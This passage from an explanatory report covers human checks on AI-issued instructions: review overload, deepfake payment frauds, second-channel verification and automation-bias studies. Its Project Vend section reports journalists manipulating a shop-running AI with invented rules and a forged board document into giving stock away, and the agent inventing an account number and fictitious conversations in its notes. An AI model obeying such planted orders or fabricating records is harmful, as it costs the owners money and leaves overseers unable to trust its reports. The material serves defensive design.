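Suppose the system's output doubles to 4,000 instructions a week and the firm hires no more reviewers. If the firm still requires approval for every instruction and each review still takes six minutes, the backlog grows by 2,000 instructions a week. After a month the reviewers have four weeks of work waiting, and managers will be pressing them to hurry.

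They can clear the queue by spending three minutes on each instruction. If this halves the catch rate to 30%, they will stop 24 of the 80 wrong instructions, the same number as before, and miss 56 instead of 16. If the false rejection rate stays the same, they will also reject 196 sound instructions a week instead of 98.

The firm would do better to keep the six-minute checks and review only half the instructions. Even if it chose that half at random, reviewers would stop 24 wrong instructions and reject only 98 sound ones. Choosing the half with the highest expected losses would prevent more damage. The advantage depends on how quickly the catch rate falls as reviewers speed up. If they could work twice as fast and still catch 50% of errors, checking everything would be better unless the riskiest half contained most of the likely damage.

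Overload also raises the minimum loss that justifies a check. If the catch rate halves because reviewers are tired or distracted, and each check still costs £6, the threshold doubles to about £1,327. If they also spend half as long on each check, its cost falls to £3 and the threshold is about £827. In either case, the firm is still paying for some checks that were worthwhile before the overload but no longer are.

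### Code review under a productivity target

The best evidence on what happens when AI output grows faster than the capacity to check it comes from programming. Programmers submit each change to a shared program as a pull request, which colleagues traditionally review before it becomes part of the program. Although a pull request isn't strictly an instruction to a person, the reviewer is in much the same position as the clerk, because she can approve, question or stop what an AI system has produced.

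In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

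The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and the company moved much of the checking to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
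| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before because there were so many more of them, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers were short of time, but it does not prove that they were approving code carelessly, since an approval without comment may follow a careful reading.

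The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Many of the old reviews may have caught little, so the company lost little by dropping them. Or the faults may take longer to appear, since these measures would miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The study does not include a catch rate for either the human or the automated reviews, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

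The study also covers only one company, which had embraced AI and did not limit spending on the tools. Surveys suggest that reviewers elsewhere are under similar pressure. Most respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests and a problem with low-effort, AI-written submissions from newcomers. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with 24 interviews, said the burden can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

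Adding an AI reviewer may not free much human time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines software projects that adopted Copilot Reviewer, GitHub's automated code reviewer. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. In the survey for *Level Up!*, developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. That is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may have been the most eager to try AI review.

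He and colleagues advise companies to plan reviewing capacity as carefully as output. They recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that nobody looks at. Deciding in advance matters because people will skip reviews anyway once the queue is long enough, and a tired reviewer is likely to skip whichever changes happen to be left.

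### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times then reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, on a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior executive responsible for the site's infrastructure. The note reportedly required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change.

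Amazon denies that it made such a rule. It told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that these engineers do not need a senior colleague's sign-off, and in its own statement it calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools "false". However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, roughly 335 systems are affected, including those for ordering and payments.

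Whatever Amazon actually did, the reported sign-off rule and the "controlled friction" are different ways of choosing what to check. The sign-off rule selects changes by who made them and how, on the assumption that a junior engineer with an AI tool is more likely to be wrong. The "controlled friction" selects them by how much damage an error could do. Under the sign-off rule, a senior engineer must review a junior colleague's harmless change to an internal page, while another senior engineer can make an AI-assisted change to the payment system without anyone else's approval. The "controlled friction" avoids this, but it adds work to safe changes as well as risky ones. The cost rule suggests combining the two, because the expected loss depends on both the chance of an error and the damage it would do.

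Amazon says that only one of the outages under discussion involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the error spread further than it should have. A check that covered only AI-written code would have missed this. A senior engineer might have caught the bad advice, unless she trusted the same wiki. Limiting how far errors can spread would also have helped, because it reduces the damage from any mistake that reviewers miss.

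### Keeping people who can refuse

Under the cost rule, the purpose of a check is to protect the organisation from mistakes and fraud. The rule doesn't cover harmful or illegal instructions that the organisation's own leaders want carried out. Such instructions don't count as wrong under the definition used so far, because the leaders know the facts and approve.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines the extreme case of a leader who tries to seize power illegally. Such a leader has always needed soldiers, officials and other staff to cooperate, and enough of them can defeat the attempt by refusing. If AI systems can do their work, the leader no longer needs their consent. The same reasoning applies to smaller abuses, such as an executive who wants to destroy records before an investigation. Today the executive may need a records clerk, who can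 refuse or tell the investigators. Organisations therefore have a reason to keep a person in some steps even where software is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes.

One objection is that people often don't refuse. In the recent Polish version of Milgram's experiment, only about one participant in ten stopped before the end. Whether a few refusals matter depends on how the organisation divides the work. Suppose five people each have an independent 10% chance of refusing. If an act requires the consent of all five, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 41%. If any one of them can carry it out, and the software passes the task along until someone agrees, the act is blocked only if all five refuse, which has a chance of one in 100,000. Real people's decisions are not independent, as the coins task showed, and a leader can choose obedient staff, so these figures illustrate the effect of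 the arrangement and do not predict how often people would refuse.

Having a person check instructions takes time. A firm may lose business to competitors that let AI systems act at once, and an army may lose lives. The delay is hard to justify for thousands of routine instructions, but few instructions give someone the means to commit a serious abuse. If ten a week involve destroying records, dismissing staff or granting access to critical systems, checking each for six minutes takes one hour a week.

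Developers could also train AI systems to refuse, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for requests to help with a coup. This takes almost no time and works for any number of requests. However, whoever controls the system may be able to remove the refusals or give the system a hidden loyalty, and staff would have no easy way to find out. Human refusal is a useful second safeguard because the same person cannot stop every employee from refusing at once.

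Having an employee check an instruction works only if she can tell what she is being asked to do. An AI system could divide an abuse into small tasks that each look routine. If it tells a clerk to delete file 4417 without mentioning that investigators have asked for the file, she has no apparent reason to refuse.

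## Confirming that an instruction comes from who it claims

An employee may understand what an instruction would do and still be mistaken about who gave it. An outsider may be using AI to pose as her manager, or the firm's real AI system may be passing on an order that somebody planted in the material it reads. Contacting the manager will expose an impostor, but confirming that the system sent the instruction won't expose a planted order, because the system did send it.

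### The Arup payments and the Ferrari call

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a "confidential transaction". According to the lawyer Ed Holmes, the sender claimed to be the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee was suspicious at first. He then joined a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues, and their familiar faces and voices reassured him, as Dezeen recounts. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, a synthetic video or recording that imitates a real person. On the false finance chief's instructions, the employee transferred HK$200 million, or US$25.6 million according to Fortune (2024), to five Hong Kong bank accounts in 15 payments.

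He discovered the fraud only when he raised the matter with headquarters afterwards. Doing so before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss. The fraudsters had arranged both the message and the video call that seemed to confirm it, so the call was not an independent check.

Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the imitations from video and audio on YouTube and recorded them in advance, with no dialogue with the employee (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). An unexpected question might therefore have exposed the fraud. Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images but said they had not compromised its internal systems, according to MyJoyOnline. The employee could make the payments himself, so the criminals did not need access to those systems.

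A Ferrari executive resisted a similar approach in July 2024. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to expect a non-disclosure agreement and asked for "utmost discretion". Both the phone number and the profile picture differed from Vigna's usual ones.

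In a phone call that followed, the caller convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent and said he was using another number because the matter was confidential. He wanted the executive to arrange a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates. The executive became suspicious and began to notice a slightly mechanical intonation. When he said he needed to identify the caller and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, the call ended abruptly.

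Both employees had doubts, but only the Ferrari executive tested his before acting. He put his question to the caller on a line the caller had chosen, so it wasn't a second-channel check. It worked because the fraudster didn't know the answer. Someone who had broken into Vigna's messages might have known it, but a call to Vigna's usual number would have exposed even that impostor.

### Confirmation that the fraudsters arrange

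In February 2026, Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of its parent bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. The sender asked for urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury to save a foreign deal important to Intesa, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). Someone then phoned Molesini using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm and confirmed the request.

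Molesini asked the finance department to make the transfers, and the bank sent about €95 million, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*, which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says roughly €53 million has been recovered and around €36 million is still missing.

American prosecutors describe a very similar method in an indictment unsealed in November 2026. They allege that three men and their accomplices stole about $129 million from businesses between July 2024 and February 2026. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* sets out the alleged steps. The group looked for accounting employees who could approve large transfers, and used an electronic signature service to send them non-disclosure agreements that appeared to come from their chief executive. It then arranged a call in which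 an AI imitation of the chief executive referred the employee to someone posing as a lawyer handling the deal, who said where to send the money.

According to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026), one of the accused kept a handwritten script for his part as the lawyer. It included lines meant to stop victims from discussing the calls with colleagues, who might have raised doubts.

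In both schemes, the fraudsters supplied a second, seemingly independent person who agreed with the first, so the victims never checked through a second channel. According to the American indictment, the conspirators usually took the identities of real lawyers, so an employee who looked up the name would have found a genuine profile. To discover the fraud, she would have had to ring the law firm on its published number and ask the real lawyer about the deal.

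In one alleged attempt at a New York investment bank in October 2024, an employee authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it before the money left. Back-office staff can provide a useful check because they have not had a long, persuasive phone call with the supposed chief executive or promised him secrecy.

### Reported losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It includes figures for business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment:

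| Business email compromise, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |
| Cases in which the complaint mentions AI | 135 | $30.3 million | about $224,000 |

Complaints that mention AI therefore account for about 0.5% of cases and 1% of losses. The real share is probably higher, because victims who never learn that a voice was synthetic will not report that it was. The FBI makes the same point about investment scams. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, also reported by Help Net Security, 41% of chief information security officers said their organisation had experienced at least one deepfake incident on an employee's audio call in the previous 12 months, and 36% said the same of video calls. An incident need not involve a loss, so the survey is consistent with the FBI's figures.

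Even if the FBI's figure for AI is several times too low, most reported losses come from frauds that may not need AI. Someone posing as the finance chief on WhatsApp persuaded an employee of the Foschini Group, a South African retailer, to help transfer R22 million. The fraud also involved a non-disclosure agreement and a call from a supposed lawyer, according to ITWeb's *How to protect your business and people against impersonation attacks*. A firm that only trains its staff to spot deepfakes would be poorly prepared for a fraud that relies on a profile picture and a plausible story, whereas calling the real finance chief would work against both.

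### Recognising a synthetic face or voice

People are bad at recognising AI-generated faces. In a study published in June 2026, the psychologist Amy Dawel and her colleagues showed 45 adults sets of three faces and asked which one was AI-generated. Before training, the adults chose correctly 41% of the time, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet (*Yapay zekayla oluşturulmuş bir yüzü ayırt etmeyi öğrenebilir misiniz?*). Guessing would be right 33% of the time. We would expect a score of 41% if they recognised about 12% of the AI-generated faces and guessed the rest.

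Dawel's explanation is that AI-generated faces tend towards the mathematical average of the faces in the training data. They look symmetrical and attractive and can seem familiar, but people expect a fake to look odd. Her laboratory had previously found that people judged AI-generated faces to be human more often than real faces. Her team therefore trained participants for about an hour to judge a face as a whole, using qualities such as symmetry and memorability, rather than search for flaws such as mismatched earrings, which modern systems have largely eliminated.

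The experiment used still pictures, so its 41% figure does not apply to calls, where a moving face and a voice offer more clues. Khaleej Times' *Deepfake fraud* (2026) relays advice from security vendors to watch for unnatural blinking and listen for missing breaths. But an employee on a call also has to think about the request, and a poor connection can make a real colleague sound mechanical.

Listening for fake voices would be a weak safeguard even if staff were fairly good at it, because most calls are genuine. Suppose a large firm's managers make 10,000 calls a year about payments, and fraudsters make another ten. If staff recognise 60% of the fake calls and wrongly suspect 5% of the genuine ones, they will stop six frauds, miss four and challenge 500 genuine calls. Only about one suspicion in 84 will be correct. Staff who have embarrassed themselves a few times will probably stop voicing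 their suspicions.

These figures are invented, but the problem remains unless false suspicions are very rare. Odd intonation is still a good reason to check, as it was at Ferrari, but a natural voice doesn't justify skipping the check. If the procedure applies to every new payee, the employee doesn't have to accuse anyone of being a machine.

### A genuine sender with a false order

Fideuram's chairman, Molesini, received a fake instruction, but the finance department's instruction really did come from him. If the staff had rung him on a number from the bank's own directory, he would presumably have confirmed the transfers, because he believed in the deal. To find the fraud, they had to trace the order back another step and ask Messina.

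Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in an experiment called Project Vend that an AI system can be in the same position as Molesini. Anthropic and Andon Labs, the startup behind Andon Market, had a model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius.

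In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test both set-ups. According to Joanna Stern's account for the Journal, which To Vima republished, nearly 70 journalists got access to the first version and tried to persuade it not to charge them. One of them, Rob Barry, made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He told Claudius that it was breaking this rule and had to stop charging for goods, and Claudius reduced every price to zero.

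The second version, with Cash in charge, initially refused price cuts. Then the reporter Katherine Long showed Claudius a forged PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the Journal's staff. She also produced notes of an invented board meeting at which the board had suspended Cash's power of approval and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, who accepted the news after the two discussed it, and everything in the shop became free again.

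Anyone who checked would have found that the new prices did come from Claudius and that Cash had agreed to them. The mistake came earlier, when Claudius treated a customer's document as an order from the owners. The clerk's purchasing agent makes the same mistake if it takes a new account number from a doctored invoice.

Cash provided little independent protection. It received the board's supposed decision through Claudius, so it had no better evidence than Claudius did. It also ran on the same model and, according to Anthropic, had many of the same blind spots. In Anthropic's own shop, Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it denied. A second AI system is more useful as a check if it gets its evidence separately, for instance from a company register that the first system cannot edit.

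The trial does not show how often an AI system in a real business would accept a forged order. The journalists were trying to break the shop, and Anthropic's Logan Graham told the Journal that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions available to Claude's users. Anthropic and Andon Labs also thought the long message history might have caused Claudius to lose track of its goals. More recent models may accept forged orders less often, but anyone who relies on a system's output still has to ask where its orders came from.

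An instruction can be false even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic reported that in the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius for a time told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. A customer who confirmed that Claudius had sent the message would still have had the wrong account number.

### Making a second-channel check

The check has to reach a person who can confirm the order from her own knowledge. For an order that appears to come from a manager, that is the manager, or whoever gave him the order if he is only passing it on. When an AI system issues the order, it is the person whose decision the system is supposed to be carrying out. The clerk with the £18,400 request for a new supplier would proceed as follows:

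1. She holds the payment before contacting anyone, so that it cannot go out while she waits for an answer. The rules for pausing an instruction determine how long she may hold it.
2. She finds the contact in a directory that neither the sender nor the AI agent can edit. She ignores any number in the request, the invoice or a recent email. The agent's record names a colleague as the buyer, so she looks that colleague up in the staff directory.
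3. She calls the colleague herself. If the colleague happens to ring first, she hangs up and calls back on the number in the directory.
4. She asks what the colleague ordered, from whom and at what price, and compares the answers with the request. If she reads out the details and asks whether they are correct, a busy colleague may simply say yes. The colleague probably doesn't know the supplier's account number, so the clerk also calls the supplier on a number from the signed contract or the colleague's earlier dealings, and has the supplier read out the account number.
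5. She records whom she called, the number and its source, the time and the answers. If the amount, payee or account changes afterwards, she starts again.

The clerk should keep this record where the agent can't write to it, because an approval entered in an agent's own log is not evidence that anybody gave it. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. Its internal notes later described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

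Calling about every instruction would take too long, but a firm can call only about those that involve a new payee or a changed account number. If these make up 3% of the invented firm's 2,000 weekly instructions, and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take ten hours a week.

The directory of suppliers' telephone numbers is a weak point. An attacker who wants to redirect payments can first send a notice that a supplier has a new number, then wait a month before sending new bank details. If an AI agent updates supplier records from incoming mail, it may enter the false number. A clerk who calls to check the bank details will then reach the fraudster, who will confirm them. The firm should therefore confirm any change of telephone number by calling the old number, and prevent agents that read outside mail from editing the directory.

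Criminals can also take over a real telephone number by getting it transferred to their own SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints of this in 2025, with losses of about $17.4 million. This is much rarer than business email compromise, but for a very large payment the firm could also ask for confirmation in person or require approval from two people.

### Code words, signed requests and payment limits

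Other safeguards take less time than a call, but they protect against different things:

| Safeguard | Outsider posing as the sender | Planted order from the real system | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-channel check | Exposes the fraud if the real sender answers | Exposes it if the call reaches the person behind the order | Somebody has changed the directory, or staff skip the call |
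| Code word | Works while the word is secret | No help if the system knows the word | The word leaks, or staff excuse a caller who has forgotten it |
| Signed request | Works while the sender's key is safe | No help if only the system signs | An attacker has taken over the sender's account |
| Payment limit | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss | The attacker splits the payment or causes another kind of harm |

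A code word works like the Ferrari executive's question, except that people agree on it in advance. It costs almost nothing and suits a small team whose members often ring one another. But people have to remember it, and anyone who overhears it can use it. If staff type it into email or Slack, an attacker with access to those accounts can find it. A question about a recent private conversation is harder for an impostor to prepare for, although a genuine manager may not remember the answer.

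A digitally signed request gives stronger proof of who sent it. The sender's software calculates the signature from the exact text of the request and a secret key, and the recipient's software checks it with a matching public key. If anyone alters a single digit of the account number, the signature no longer matches. Each request also needs a unique number and an expiry date so that a criminal can't resend a valid payment order. An electronic signature service that anyone can use to send a document doesn't provide this protection. The conspirators in the American indictment allegedly used such a service to make their approach look official.

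The signature proves that somebody used the key to sign this exact request, but not that the key's owner did. A criminal who takes over a manager's account may therefore be able to sign any request he likes. Sending a second message to the same account, or to another service that uses the same login, won't expose him. The clerk has to contact the manager through a channel that the criminal can't access with the stolen login.

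Signatures can protect against planted orders if they come from the right person. The purchasing agent's signature on its own request is not enough, because the agent will sign false requests too. But if the colleague signs the original order, including the supplier's confirmed account number, ordinary software can compare the agent's request with that order and block the request if the two differ. Similarly, the Journal's shop would have rejected Long's PDF if it had accepted policy changes only with a signature from its operators at Andon Labs. The software that checks signatures has to be separate from the model, because a customer might otherwise persuade the model to ignore a missing signature.

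Payment limits work even when every other check has failed, since they don't depend on anyone noticing the fraud. But the average Arup transfer was about HK$13 million, so a limit of HK$20 million per payment might not have stopped any of them. A limit on the day's total for new payees would be harder to avoid. Neither limit would have stopped Claudius from giving away the stock in the Journal's shop, because it did that by changing prices.

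### When nobody makes the call

Under time pressure, employees may simply not make the call. Fraudsters create that pressure deliberately, with a deal that will collapse by evening or a demand for secrecy that makes ringing a colleague feel like a breach of trust. Suppose that, when a fraudulent request arrives, staff make the call 80% of the time, the directory is correct 98% of the time, and the person who answers notices the false details 95% of the time. If these chances are independent, the catch rate is:

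0.80 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.745, or about 74%

A perfect directory would raise this to only 76%, while getting staff to make the call 95% of the time would raise it to 88%. A firm with figures like these should first make the call hard to skip, for instance by setting the payment software to block payments to a new account until someone has logged the call. Anthropic likewise found that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among its most effective changes. A hurried employee can still log a call she never made, so the firm should ring a sample of the logged contacts afterwards.

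The delay caused by a mandatory call usually costs little compared with the possible loss, though managers may object that it will hold up urgent business. At an interest rate of 5% a year, holding €95 million for one day costs about €13,000. If a fraud would cost the bank €36 million after recoveries, as it may have cost Fideuram, a one-day hold that exposes the fraud saves money on average if more than about one such request in 2,800 is fraudulent. The calculation changes if the delay would wreck a valuable deal. A fraudster will claim that it would, so the employee should also confirm the deadline through the second channel.

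## Finding the error in a genuine instruction

A call to the right person can confirm that an instruction is genuine, but the instruction can still be wrong. For example, the manager of a small warehouse approves the weekly roster that scheduling software draws up for her nine workers. According to a summary above the roster, every shift has two people and a licensed forklift driver, nobody works more than 40 hours, and the wage bill is 3% under budget. She reads the summary, glances at the grid and presses "approve". Everything in the summary matches the data the software used, but the roster has four faults.

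### How a reviewer misses an error

Her attention probably dropped long before she opened this roster. If one roster in 50 has a serious fault, she sees about one a year, and in the other weeks a careful reading finds nothing. In 2010 the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts. They explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide limited attention. A manager with other urgent work will give less attention to software that is nearly always right.

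She also sees a finished roster before she has thought about how she would staff the week. The roster becomes an anchor, a starting point that people tend to adjust too little from. She checks the names in Saturday's boxes for mistakes but doesn't ask how many people she needs on Saturday.

The summary's statement that "nobody works more than 40 hours" sounds like the result of a check, so she stops looking and doesn't add up the hours. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that language models give fluent explanations with their answers, which makes the answers more credible.

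Reading the summary more carefully wouldn't help much, because the same software selects its contents. The summary lists the hours each person works this week but not how much rest they have had since last week's final shift. To find a fault in those rest periods, she has to open a record that the summary doesn't mention.

### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. Shaw and Nave tested it with seven problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

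In the first experiment, 121 people solved the problems alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short rationale. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When it gave them a wrong answer, they used that answer 79.8% of the time.

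That figure probably makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was. Many people think of its wrong answers anyway, and the people who consulted it may already have been stuck. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids both biases. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so a faulty chatbot lowered the share they solved by about 14 percentage points. Access to it also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

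Two more experiments, with 485 and 450 participants, varied the conditions. In one, some people had only 30 seconds per problem. In the other, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table covers only problems where participants consulted the chatbot. Its columns correspond to a reviewer's catch rate and false rejection rate.

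| Condition | Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | Rejected its right answers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| No time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% |
| 30 seconds per problem | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| No reward or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Reward and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% |

Reward and feedback doubled the catch rate and lowered the false rejection rate, so participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But the chatbot's errors still hurt their performance. They solved 45.5% of the problems it got wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked alone.

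A firm can reward accuracy, but it can't as easily give immediate feedback, because a wrong payment may not come to light for months. Seeded tests are one way to provide that feedback. The experiments also differ from office work in that the chatbot was wrong half the time. A reviewer who sees one wrong instruction in 50 has far fewer chances to learn that the system makes mistakes.

### Professionals reviewing AI output

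Doctors also follow wrong advice, even though they have more knowledge and better reasons to be careful than people solving riddles for a few dollars. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

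In the trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. The group with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases may have been nearer 28 points. But nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. Everyone was also trained, so the training may have helped without being enough.

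Other studies of professionals found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is not comparable with Shaw and Nave's 79.8% because it is a share of all assessments, not just those in which the AI was wrong.

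*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no such bias in four. All four had used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where experts doing a real part of their job did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker. Much of the stronger evidence came from paid online participants doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend.

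The warehouse manager probably does better than Shaw and Nave's participants, because she knows the work and has to deal with the consequences of a bad roster. But a personal stake is not always enough. In a Volvo Cars experiment mentioned in The Straits Times, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

### Which review aids help

Designers have tried to interrupt this process at several points:

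| Aid | Purpose | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Exposes faulty reasoning | Depends on the format | Can make a wrong answer convincing |
| Own judgement first | Avoids anchoring | Mixed | Takes longer, and people find it frustrating |
| Forced delay | Gives time to think | Indirect and discouraging | Holds up sound instructions |
| Uncertainty rating | Directs attention to doubtful cases | One promising trial | A high rating may reassure people wrongly |
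| Criticism by a second model | Finds errors that the first model made | Promising, but not tested alone | Models may make the same mistakes |
| Raw evidence | Lets the reviewer check the source | Indirect | Takes time to read |

#### Explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. The researchers left the model's real mistakes in place.

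| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

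Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with a list, but not with a bare diagnosis, where radiologists accepted wrong answers about as often. The advantage over a bare diagnosis seems to come largely from radiologists accepting correct answers more often and from the model making fewer mistakes when it reasoned step by step. The acceptance rates for wrong answers also rest on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and those came from different cases.

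The list may have worked badly because it looked complete. Earlier research found that people who are shown several possibilities tend to overlook those that are missing. A radiologist given five plausible diagnoses, for example, may not think of a sixth. Similarly, if a scheduler offers the warehouse manager three rosters, he or she may choose the best of them even when all three are bad.

Explanations do not always help people catch wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a set of five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. A manager can check "Dan's last shift ended at 14:00 on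 Sunday" in seconds if it links to the time clock, but "This roster balances fairness and efficiency" is too vague to check.

#### Own judgement first

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* reports that such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in simple one-off decisions. But three of them failed when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The steps that work best also tend to annoy people, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), so staff under pressure may enter any answer just to move on.

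*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing 70 American clinicians a customised GPT-4's analysis before or after they gave their own answer. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. But the AI scored 87% alone and the researchers planted no errors, so anchoring on it usually pulled clinicians towards the right answer. The trial shows that answering first can lead to lower scores when the AI is good, but provides little evidence of how far it protects people when the AI is wrong.

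Clinicians who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case, and the others averaged 631. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, answering first takes 9% longer, which would add four and a half hours a week for a firm that spends 50 hours a week on checking.

In the same trial, clinicians who answered first typed their diagnoses into the system, which was then supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had apparently anchored on the clinician's diagnoses. A reviewer who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down her own view where the system can't read it.

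#### Delays, ratings and second models

Shaw and Nave's timed experiment suggests that organisations shouldn't rely on a forced delay to catch errors. People with unlimited time, but no particular reason to use it, accepted the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with 30 seconds.

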